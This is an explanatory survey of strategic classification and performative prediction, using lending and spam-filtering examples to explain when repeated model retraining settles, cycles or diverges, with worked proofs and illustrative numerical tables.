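# Strategic Users and Retrained Models: Do They Settle or Escalate?

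## How users and a retrained model adapt to each other

Many institutions use statistical models to make decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them, deliver their email or let a payment through. People who know or guess what such a model rewards can change their behaviour to suit it. The institution then retrains the model on data from the changed behaviour. Researchers study this loop mainly under two names. *Strategic classification* is the classification of people who can spend effort or money to change their features and get a better decision. *Performative prediction* is the wider study of predictions that alter what they predict. Researchers in both fields have to ask whether, over many rounds, the loop will settle, cycle or require ever more effort from everyone involved.

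### A bank and its applicants

A bank might score loan applicants with a model that estimates their risk of default. It fits the model to records of past borrowers, which include features such as income, account balance and payment history, and show who defaulted. It then lends to applicants whose estimated risk is below a threshold. The model in use at any time is the *deployed model*. Applicants learn from advisers or their own refusals that a high balance on the day of application helps, and some borrow from a relative for a week to show one. The bank's next batch of data therefore contains many high balances, some from people who are as likely to default as before. When the bank fits the model to this new data, a step called *retraining*, the weight on balances falls. The bank deploys the retrained model, and applicants start changing the features that now improve their scores.

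In lending, a prediction can also change the outcome without anyone trying to game the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a high risk estimate can bring a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank might fix this by predicting default at a given interest rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider strategic changes by customers harder to fix, because they undo the correlations that the bank found in its historical data. The bank's own decisions also limit what it can learn. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field, that later training data may include only approved loans, so a reliable applicant whom the bank wrongly refused never shows up as a mistake.

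*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this loop. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that result from deploying it. The function D is called the *distribution map*. In round t, the bank retrains by finding the θ with the lowest average loss on data drawn from D(θₜ), where θₜ is the model already in use, and deploys it as θₜ₊₁. If θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, the bank has reached a performatively stable point.

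### What each side wants and what it can see

The bank wants correct decisions, and applicants want to be accepted at the lowest cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines the applicant's payoff as the value of the decision minus the cost of changing features. If acceptance is worth +1 and refusal −1, a refused applicant will make a change that wins acceptance if it costs less than 2, but not if it costs more. The gain from acceptance therefore limits the cost a rational applicant will bear for one decision, but not the total over many rounds.

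The two sides' interests only partly conflict. A good student and a college looking for good students both gain when the college admits the student. Even when the other party is a criminal, the two sides' aims are rarely exact opposites. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, observe that a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details while an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms, and these goals are not opposites. A provider that assumes its enemy wants to do as much damage as possible will be too pessimistic, and may harden its filter against attacks that no spammer would find profitable.

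Users and institutions also know different things. Hardt and colleagues assume that applicants see the classifier and that the institution knows how hard it is for them to change their features. Real lenders often keep their scoring rules secret, partly from fear of manipulation, but Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also hurt the institution. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses users who must estimate a hidden classifier. The firm does not know what these users believe, so if it assumes they respond to the true rule, it can badly mispredict their behaviour.

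### Gaming and improvement

Some reactions to a model don't make it less accurate. *Gaming* is changing the features a model uses without changing the quality it is meant to predict, while *improvement* is changing the quality itself. An applicant who borrows money to raise their bank balance for a week is gaming the model, but one who pays off a credit card may have become a safer borrower.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) turned this distinction into a question about cause and effect. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired improve. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, the same extra contributions are gaming. The data on past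 applicants may look alike in both cases. Formally, a classifier's improvement is the average true quality after people respond minus the average before. The classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

Miller and colleagues show that whether a classifier encourages gaming or improvement depends on how hard the features are to change, as well as on whether they cause the outcome. They construct a case in which X causes the quality Y, Y causes a symptom Z, and the classifier uses Z alone. People can fake Z directly, but if raising X and Z together is easier than raising Z alone, they raise both. Y then rises with X, so a classifier that uses only a symptom produces real improvement. To reward improvement, however, a designer has to know the causal structure, and Miller and colleagues prove that finding a classifier that does so is, in general, as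 hard as discovering that structure. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that methods which sort features in advance into improvable and merely manipulable ones need domain knowledge that is often unavailable, and it allows both kinds of response in a single model.

The word "gaming" also carries a moral judgment, since it usually means behavior that is bad from the operator's point of view, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. A person may have a legitimate interest in controlling how they appear to a bank or search engine, whether or not their behavior counts as gaming.

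Gaming breaks the link between a feature and repayment, so the bank has to revise the model at the next retraining. When people improve a feature that helps cause repayment, the link can stay intact because more people have the feature and more people repay.

### Change that the model did not cause

A bank's model can get worse for reasons other than applicants gaming it. For example, a recession can make borrowers with the same incomes and balances default more often. *Concept drift* is any change over time in the relation between features and outcomes, whatever its cause. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish exogenous shifts, which would have happened without the model, from endogenous ones, which result from deploying it.

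Changes in the data that have outside causes, such as a recession, are easy to confuse with changes people make in response to the model, because retraining is the usual remedy for both. But loan applicants, unlike a recession, respond to the bank's new model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, an early study of spam filtering as a game, criticized the drift-handling methods of the time for assuming that changes in the data did not depend on the classifier.

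In the basic theory of performative prediction, the model is the only cause of change in the data, so the same model must always produce the same data. A bank can roughly test this by redeploying last year's model. If the data differ from last year's, something other than the current model has affected them. The cause may still be the applicants, because they remember the tricks they have already learned.

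### Four outcomes, and what to measure

The loop *settles* when the model, users' behaviour and the error rate all stop changing. It *cycles* when they keep returning to earlier states. It *escalates* when effort, strictness or harm keeps rising on one or both sides over the period studied. In a fourth pattern, a *steady rate with changing tactics*, the rate of errors or losses stays roughly flat while both sides keep replacing their methods.

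Dalvi and colleagues produced an early example of cycling. Their simulated spammer could only add words to a message, and chose words typical of legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter no longer counted those words as signs of legitimate mail, because so much spam now contained them. When the spammer switched to other words, the filter came to associate the first set with legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two values. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that the spammer always assumed a filter of the same simple type.

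Whether an observer reports settling or escalation depends on which quantity they measure. The invented figures below describe five rounds at a bank whose model gives some weight to account balance and the rest to payment history.

| Round | Weight on balance | Wrong decisions | Average applicant's spending to raise the score | Bank's losses from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 8% | $20 | $4.0 million |
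| 2 | 0.2 | 8% | $35 | $3.1 million |
| 3 | 0.6 | 8% | $50 | $2.7 million |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8% | $70 | $2.6 million |
| 5 | 0.6 | 8% | $95 | $2.6 million |

The bank's finance department, reading the last column, would conclude that the problem has settled. (Losses can fall at a constant error rate if the mistakes move from large loans to small ones.) An engineer tracking the weight would see a cycle, but one who checked only in rounds 1, 3 and 5 would see no change. The error rate looks like a stalemate. For applicants, the loop has escalated, because they now spend almost five times as much as they did at the start.

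This bank has not settled by the definition above, whatever its accounts show. The other three labels can all apply at once to different quantities, so a claim that a loop escalates means little until its author says what is rising. The number of wrong decisions can also rise while the error rate stays the same. An 8% error rate means 800 wrong decisions in 10,000 applications and 1,600 in 20,000.

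### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described the opposite case with a parable in which a solvent bank fails in 1932 because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, have no effect on its orbit, Merton remarked. A footnote mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity" among the idea's other names.

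In 1954, Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern with a mathematical argument about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did the same for prices. Suppose a published forecast p, between 0 and 1, leads to an outcome R(p), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where the outcome equals the forecast, and a forecast at that point comes true even after it is published.

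The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but not that anyone will reach it by trial and error. If R(p) = 1 − p, which is roughly the case of drivers who avoid whichever road the radio says will be busy, a forecast of 0.5 comes true. But a forecaster who starts with 0.2 and then always publishes the last outcome as the next forecast will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, which dates from 1975, Goodhart (1984) warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. People now usually cite the law in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with the number of books in a pupil's home, which correlates with success at school. If an admissions office used that number, parents could fill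 an attic with unread books. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that performative prediction covers more than such manipulation. Drivers who follow a navigation system onto the fastest route, for example, make it slow without trying to manipulate anything.

Computer scientists came to the problem by studying abuse such as spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter on 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam, and it missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481, while a filter designed to anticipate the additions missed 93. Brückner and Scheffer then modelled filtering as a game in which the filter's owner commits to a filter first and the spammer responds, and Hardt and colleagues applied the same order of moves to people seeking loans or college places. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework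 that includes these games as special cases, and used it to study what happens if the institution keeps retraining its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this framework differs from the forecasting problem of the 1950s partly because a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and partly because there may be no model of the chosen type that fits perfectly, so a stable model need not be the best one.

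### A balance or a chase

Perdomo and colleagues propose to see retraining as a "natural equilibrating dynamic", in which each round can bring the model closer to one that suits the data it produces. They write that practitioners often regard it instead as a "cat and mouse game", an unwelcome chore that never ends. Dalvi and colleagues had earlier taken that view of spam, calling it a "never-ending game".

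Much of the disagreement depends on whether users' possible responses stay the same. If they do, the distribution map is fixed and retraining has a fixed target, although it may still overshoot. But the spammers whom Dalvi and colleagues describe first inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, then invented new tricks when filters caught those. Each new trick changes the map. The map may be closer to fixed for loan applicants who can adjust only a handful of features than for professional spammers.

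Mathematical theory can show that retraining settles or cycles under stated assumptions, and which assumption makes the difference, but it can't show whether real users satisfy those assumptions. Simulations can run for thousands of rounds and start from real records, but the researcher usually writes the rule for how users respond. For example, Hardt and colleagues used real review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, but had to estimate how difficult each change would be for a spammer. They tested their classifier against more and less gaming than they had predicted. This guards against misjudging how much users will game the classifier, but does little against kinds of gaming they didn't anticipate.

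Experiments with people capture real responses, and researchers can keep one group under an unchanged model to separate the effect of retraining from ordinary learning. But the stakes are usually small, the rounds are few, and participants rarely have an industry selling them tools. Records of deployed systems cover years of use with higher stakes and such an industry, but they don't show what would have happened over the same years without retraining. Companies can also count only the abuse they detect, so a rising count may reflect more abuse or better detection, and a falling count may mean that abusers have moved to a channel that nobody monitors.

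## Theory: when repeated retraining settles

When users always respond to a given model in the same way, mathematicians can work out whether retraining will settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved the main result, that retraining settles if a small change to the model causes a small enough change in the data and the bank's loss function has the right shape. Later researchers extended this to users who react slowly, to neural networks and to banks that keep their old data. But retraining can settle on a bad model, and one of the most promising recent results does not apply well to users who game the model.

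The *performative risk* of a model θ is its average loss on D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively stable point is a model that best fits the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk. A bank can use its current data to check whether its model is stable, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check whether the model is optimal, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

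### How far the data move

To measure how much a population changes, Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each population is a heap of earth spread over the possible combinations of features and outcomes, the distance between two populations is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. If every applicant's balance rises by $100, the old and new populations are $100 apart. If one applicant in ten raises their balance by $1,000, the distance is also $100.

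A distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if, for every pair of models θ and θ′, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. When ε is zero, nobody reacts to the model.

In a simple model of gaming, ε measures how easy it is for people to fake their features. Suppose a bank computes a risk score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Applicants want a low score, but changing a feature takes effort equal to 1/(2ε) times the square of the change. The benefit of a change grows in proportion to its size while the effort grows with its square, so every applicant moves their features from x to x − εθ, where θ is the vector of weights. If the bank changes its weights by some amount, everyone's features move by ε times that amount.

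The sensitivity condition also rules out sudden jumps, which real institutions can create. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

### The convergence theorem

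The theorem also requires two properties of the loss function. The loss is *γ-strongly convex* if the curve of the loss on one person's record, plotted against the model's parameters, is a bowl that bends upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. Such a bowl has a single lowest point, and at a distance r from that point its slope is at least γr. The loss is *β-jointly smooth* if a change in the parameters or in the record changes the slope by at most β times the size of that change.

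Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss has both properties and ε < γ/β, retraining converges from any starting model to a unique stable point. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance falls exponentially, which optimisation researchers call a linear rate.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that are a distance d apart. When the bank retrains on the data from θ, it gets the model G(θ).

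1. Because the distribution map is ε-sensitive, the data from θ and the data from φ are at most εd apart.
2. Because the loss is smooth, this difference in the data changes the average slope of the loss, at any given parameters, by at most βεd.
3. G(φ) lies at the bottom of the bowl for φ's data, where the average slope is zero. On θ's data, the slope at that same place is therefore at most βεd.
4. Because the loss is strongly convex, a place with a slope of at most βεd lies within βεd/γ of the bottom of the bowl. For θ's data, the bottom is G(θ).

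After one round of retraining, two models that were d apart are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model, and that retraining leaves this model unchanged.

The speed of convergence depends heavily on the factor εβ/γ. When it is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining cut the distance to the stable point about a thousandfold. When it is 0.95, the same reduction takes about 135 rounds, or more than eleven years for a bank that retrains monthly. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) constructed a case in which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees, so a better proof could not improve these figures in general. The theorem also needs all of its assumptions. For each one, Perdomo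 and colleagues found an example in which retraining never converges without it.

The assumptions exclude some very common methods. Farina and Perdomo note that squared error and logistic loss, the standard choices for linear models, are not strongly convex on each individual record. For a single applicant, the bank can raise the weight on balance and lower the weight on income so that the score, and therefore the loss, stays the same. Banks can fix this by adding a penalty for large weights.

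The theorem also assumes that the bank sees the whole population. If the bank sees only a sample in each round, Perdomo and colleagues need the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β), and can then show only that the model ends up close to the stable point. The number of records they require grows exponentially with the number of features. A sample can also mislead in a way peculiar to this field. A company might test a model on a few users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) identify the worst case as one where the test users' behavior makes the predictions come true and the wider population's behavior then makes them false.

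Many systems adjust the deployed model a little as new records arrive instead of refitting it from scratch. This also converges when ε < γ/β, if the step sizes are suitable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a choice between deploying after every small update and making many updates before each deployment. Frequent deployment works well when users react weakly, but when they react strongly it is faster to gather more data between deployments, because the process then resembles full retraining.

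### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal X, either +1 or −1. Without a forecast, the coin would land heads with probability 0.5 + μX. The forecaster's model gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θX, and this forecast shifts the true probability by εθX, to 0.5 + μX + εθX.

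Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The forecaster measures errors by their squares, so retraining sets the new forecast θ to the frequency of heads in the latest data, which is 0.2 + 0.2 × old θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining produces 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and tends to 0.25. The distances from 0.25 are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, each a fifth of the one before. This ratio equals the theorem's εβ/γ, which is 0.2 here because β and γ are both 2.

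The average loss of a deployed model is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.333, a different point from the one where retraining settles.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1940 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecast of 75% matches the frequency of heads. The optimal model forecasts 83%, which is too high but raises the frequency of heads to 77%. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the loss in accuracy from forecasting too high. If the forecaster retrained on the data from the optimal model, θ would fall to 0.267 and then return to 0.25 with further retraining.

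Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of predicting well *learning* and *steering*. Retraining involves only learning, because it treats the latest data as fixed and ignores how the next model will change them. In strategic classification, the optimum is the model a bank would choose if it could foresee every applicant's response. But steering isn't always desirable. For example, a bank could in principle make its forecasts more accurate by charging risky customers so much interest that they reliably default.

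### Why a stable model can be a poor one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimum, where L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a record. When ε is small enough, this guarantees that stable points and optima are close. For the coin above, with θ between 0 and 1, L_z is 2 and the bound is 0.4. The true distance is 0.083, and 0.4 is a large part of the range of possible models, so the bound is not very informative even in this mild case.

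With stronger feedback, a stable model can be the worst one available. This happens when the coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0), ε is 0.8, and θ is restricted to between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps every forecast between 0 and 1. All the conditions of the theorem hold, since εβ/γ is 0.8. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0.5 predicts heads with certainty when X = 1, and the coin lands heads 90% of the time, for an average loss of 0.10. Retraining lowers θ to 0.4, and the loss on the new data is 0.154. The next round lowers θ to 0.32, and the loss rises to 0.189. Each new model fits the latest data better than the old one did, but deploying it changes the data and raises the loss. Retraining converges to θ = 0, where the forecaster always says 50%, the coin is fair, and the loss is 0.25, the highest that any permitted model produces.

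The forecaster could not see this in the data. Once θ reaches 0, the recorded outcomes look like fair coin flips, for which the best forecast is 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

Performative risk also leaves out what applicants spend on gaming, because it measures only the institution's own errors. In the simple model of gaming, every applicant moves their features by the same amount, −εθ, so their ranking doesn't change. At a stable model with weights θ, each applicant still spends ε‖θ‖²/2 in every round (half of ε times the sum of the squared weights) to keep their place. This waste continues even after the loop has settled and the bank's model, the applicants' behaviour and the error rate have all stopped changing.

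### Slow reactions, neural networks and old data

Applicants who remember old tricks, or who hear about a new model late, violate the assumption that the same model always produces the same data. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next population depend on both the current population and the deployed model. The sensitivity ε limits both effects. Retraining now settles if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 0.5, whereas the original theorem allows any value below 1.

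A small example from Brown and colleagues shows why memory makes settling harder. The model is a single number, θ, that predicts an outcome, and the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome + θ). Retraining sets θ equal to the last outcome, so the two effects add up and each gap between successive models is 2ε times the one before. At ε = 0.4 the gaps shrink by a fifth each round and the model tends to 5, but at ε = 0.6 they grow by a fifth each round.

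Delay alone does less harm. Brown and colleagues consider a population of several groups, in which one group responds to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. The original condition, ε < γ/β, still guarantees convergence, though it takes longer. If a bank waits for every group to catch up before retraining, it retrains fewer times, but in their simulation of loan applications this took more rounds overall. Memory also weakens the guarantee on quality, because the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models becomes 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)), which at ε = 0.5 is twice the original bound.

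Neural networks raise a separate problem because their loss isn't convex in their parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. Most users also don't react to parameters, which they never see. In 2023, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel therefore restated the conditions in terms of predictions. Their version requires that models making similar predictions produce similar data, and that the loss be strongly convex in the prediction. Khorsandi and colleagues refined this version, proving that retraining converges if √ε·M/γ < 1, where M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and ε is based on a different measure of distance between populations.

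Squared error is convex in this sense because it is a parabola in the prediction, whatever network produced it. But the theorem also assumes that a blend of any two available models is itself available, which may not be true for networks of a fixed size. It also assumes that each retraining finds the best available model, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

A bank can also use its old data. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that retraining on an average of the two latest datasets converges for values of √ε·M/γ up to about 1.155 instead of 1, under slightly stronger assumptions about the data. The proof also works for longer averages but gives no better limit, although longer averages settled faster in their credit-scoring simulation. Khorsandi and colleagues also construct a problem, under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, in which no weighting of past datasets can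 shrink the distance to less than εβ/(2γ) times its previous value each round, half the factor for ordinary retraining.

Farina and Perdomo prove a much more general result by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. Their bank retrains on all the records it has collected, keeps every model, and picks one at random whenever it needs a prediction. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produces. For strongly convex losses, the possible gain from switching to a single model falls roughly in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The result assumes nothing about how people respond, so it holds even for responses that jump or that make ordinary retraining alternate forever.

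The proof uses a known result that the total loss of such learning methods stays close to that of the best single model in hindsight. This holds for any sequence of records, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing each model, so it also holds when users react to each model.

This result guarantees only that the mixture is stable on average. An applicant still faces a model drawn at random, so two identical applicants may get different decisions. The individual models need not converge, and applicants may keep adjusting to whichever one they meet. However, a guarantee this general seems hard to achieve without randomness. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that when εβ/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model is computationally intractable in general, even for well-behaved losses.

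All these results depend on facts about users that nobody has established. Brown and colleagues admit that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed rule governs people's responses, "let alone its sensitivity". Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world.

### Regularisation and stable signals

A bank that can't make its applicants less responsive can change its own loss function. *Regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights, usually to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it also makes retraining more stable. Adding δ/2 times the sum of the squared weights raises γ by δ. The penalty doesn't affect how the slope responds to the data, which is the only kind of smoothness that the proof above uses. A large enough penalty therefore satisfies the condition for any finite ε. However, such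 a penalty could make the model useless, because if all the weights are close to zero, nobody has a reason to game the model, but it barely distinguishes between applicants.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that under certain assumptions the penalised model keeps the most important information. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. For a video with features x, the average outcome after the platform deploys a model h is

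average outcome = α f\*(x) + β h(x).

Here f\* is the *stable signal*, something like the quality of the video, which doesn't depend on the model, and α is its strength. The symbol β now stands for the strength of the feedback from predictions to outcomes, not for smoothness. The model may arbitrarily change how often each kind of video appears in the data, as long as no kind disappears.

Suppose the platform minimises squared error plus a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. For each video, the best prediction is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ. Retraining therefore follows the rule

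new prediction = (α f\*(x) + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

Such a rule is affine, meaning that it multiplies the old value by a constant and adds a second constant. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so unless retraining starts at the fixed point, it converges exactly when |β| < 1 + δ. The fixed point is α f\*(x)/(1 + δ − β). At this point, every video's prediction is the same multiple of its quality, so the model ranks the videos correctly.

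If α = 1 and β = 3, feedback is three times as strong as quality. We measure quality and watch time relative to the average video. For a video with a quality of 1, retraining from 0 without a penalty gives predictions of 1, 4, 13 and 40, which grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 6, the predictions are 0.14, 0.20 and 0.23, and they tend to 0.25. With the same penalty, the predictions for a video with a quality of 2 tend to 0.5.

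The predictions are in the right order but too low. When the model predicts 0.25, the actual watch time is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, seven times the prediction. This hardly matters to a platform that only needs to rank videos, but a bank that sets interest rates from predicted risks would have to correct the figures first.

In this example, the stable point of the original loss, without the penalty, is worse. It is α f\*(x)/(1 − β), which is −0.5 for the video with a quality of 1 and −1 for the one with a quality of 2. Both predictions come true, since 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5 and 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1. But the better video has the lower score and the shorter watch time, because the platform has pushed it down the rankings. Whenever β is above 1, the model that is stable for the original loss ranks videos in reverse order of quality, while the penalised model ranks them correctly.

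Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. Each change in the predictions is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change, so three successive models are enough to find β. In the example, the predictions 0, 0.143 and 0.204 change first by 0.143 and then by 0.061. The ratio is 3/7, and multiplying it by 1 + δ = 7 gives β = 3. The platform can then calculate α f\* and the original stable point without waiting for retraining to converge, even when retraining is diverging. The method assumes that the platform sees exact averages. With limited data, it works best early on, because the changes soon become too small to distinguish from noise.

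The conclusion about ranking depends on feedback being equally strong everywhere. Hardt extends the convergence result to feedback that varies with x, and retraining then settles if the strongest feedback is below 1 + δ. But at the fixed point, each video's signal is divided by a different number. With δ = 6, a video with quality 1 and feedback 1 ends up at 1/6, or 0.17, while a worse video with quality 0.8 and feedback 3 ends up at 0.8/4, or 0.20. A heavier penalty reduces the distortion, and at δ = 20 the better video is ahead again.

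If the signal or the feedback changes over time, a large enough penalty still removes the influence of the starting model, but the predictions settle only if the signal and the feedback do. When these follow a seasonal pattern, the model eventually repeats one too. In this case the two-step method for measuring feedback also fails, because changes in the predictions reflect both the model's effect and outside changes.

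If a platform only needs the order of its predictions, Hardt's alternative to the penalty is to rescale them all to a fixed overall size after each retraining. With positive feedback of any strength, the predictions then converge to the direction of the stable signal, though perhaps slowly, unless they start exactly opposite to it. If clicks depend 90% on a video's position and 10% on its quality, each round reduces the error (measured as the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal) by at least a tenth, so a tenfold reduction can take 22 rounds. Similar algebra applies to language models that learn partly from the output of earlier models, with human-written text as the stable signal.

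### Does the stable signal survive gaming?

Hardt's assumption suits predictions that change outcomes. For example, when a bank charges more for loans it considers risky, a borrower's chance of default might well be their underlying risk plus some multiple of the predicted risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term *outcome performativity* for the case where predictions change only outcomes, not features.

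In the standard model of strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues also use, applicants who game the system, by contrast, change their features but keep their labels. A platform can learn a video's quality from its features because the quality stays with the video. But an applicant can borrow money to raise the balance they show the bank without becoming more reliable. After gaming, the same balance belongs to a different mixture of people, so the average outcome for that balance changes. Hardt lets the model change how common each balance is, but lets it change the average outcome at each balance only through the feedback term.

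Gaming does fit the assumption in one special case, when every applicant shifts their features by the same amount and default risk depends linearly on their original features. People who show any given set of features after gaming are then riskier than those who showed it before, by the same amount for every set. A general version of Hardt's assumption allows this, because it lets the prediction for one set of features affect outcomes at others. If the bank fits a linear model with a constant term by ordinary squared error, the first retraining finds the correct weights and the second finds the correct constant. Further retraining changes nothing, however easy gaming is.

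Real applicants differ in how easily they can game. Suppose 50 of a bank's 100 applicants have high balances and repay 90% of the time, while the other 50 have low balances and repay 60% of the time. If 25 of the low-balance applicants borrow money to show a high balance, 75 people now show one, and 60 of them repay (45 of the original 50 and 15 of the 25 gamers). The repayment rate at a high balance falls ten percentage points, from 90% to 80%. If the other 25 low-balance applicants do the same, it falls only five more points, to 75%. So if the number of gamers rises in proportion to the reward for a high balance, the repayment rate doesn't follow the straight line that Hardt's basic rule requires. Hardt allows some curved responses, but only if the bank uses a loss function that matches the curve, so the bank would have to know the curve in advance.

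When all 50 have borrowed, nobody shows a low balance any more. This breaks the condition that every feature value must remain in the data. The bank can no longer learn how people with low balances behave, and a high balance predicts only the average repayment rate of 75%.

When there is little gaming, a straight line may be a fair approximation. The feedback is negative, meaning that the more the bank rewards a high balance, the less informative a high balance becomes. When there is more gaming, the bank must rely instead on the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, which covers changes in both features and labels. It can still meet the condition ε < γ/β by using a heavy penalty, but it loses Hardt's assurance that the penalised model will rank people correctly.

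## Theory: when retraining cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic

The simplest loop that can fail to settle follows a single line of arithmetic:

next model = 1 − b × current model.

Here the model is one number, which could be the weight a bank puts on account balance. If the bank ignores balances, nobody games them, and the data support a weight of 1. The more weight the bank deploys, the more applicants borrow money to show a high balance, and each unit of weight lowers the best-fitting weight by b. Starting from 0, retraining gives these weights:

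| b | Weight in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Settles at 0.667 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | Swings ever wider |

The bank over-corrects because each retraining fixes the last model's mistake as if applicants would carry on as before, and so makes the opposite mistake. When the bank ignores balances, they predict repayment well, so it gives them full weight at the next retraining. Applicants respond, balances stop predicting repayment, and the bank drops them, which makes them predictive again. At b = 1.5 the bank goes further and counts a high balance against the applicant. The self-defeating traffic forecast that alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 followed the same rule with b = 1. Fybish and Susnjak list oscillation among the known risks of retraining.

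All three cases have a stable weight, 1/(1 + b). When b is 1.5, this is 0.4, and a bank that happened to deploy 0.4 would keep it. From any other start, each retraining moves the weight to the other side of 0.4 and 1.5 times as far away. A bank could avoid this by moving only halfway from its current weight to the newly fitted one. Starting from 0, its next weights would be 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, and they would settle at 0.4. Fitting the model to data from the last two rounds, as Khorsandi and colleagues propose, also makes the weights settle here for any b below 2.

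### Four ways to break the convergence theorem

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the population responds smoothly and weakly enough, and that the loss function has the right shape. Their counterexamples each drop one of these conditions.

In the first example, the response has a jump. The model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the forecaster switches to 1, which produces an outcome of 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely, and every forecast is off by 1, the largest possible error. Retraining more cautiously can't reach a stable forecast because none exists. The best available forecast is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5.

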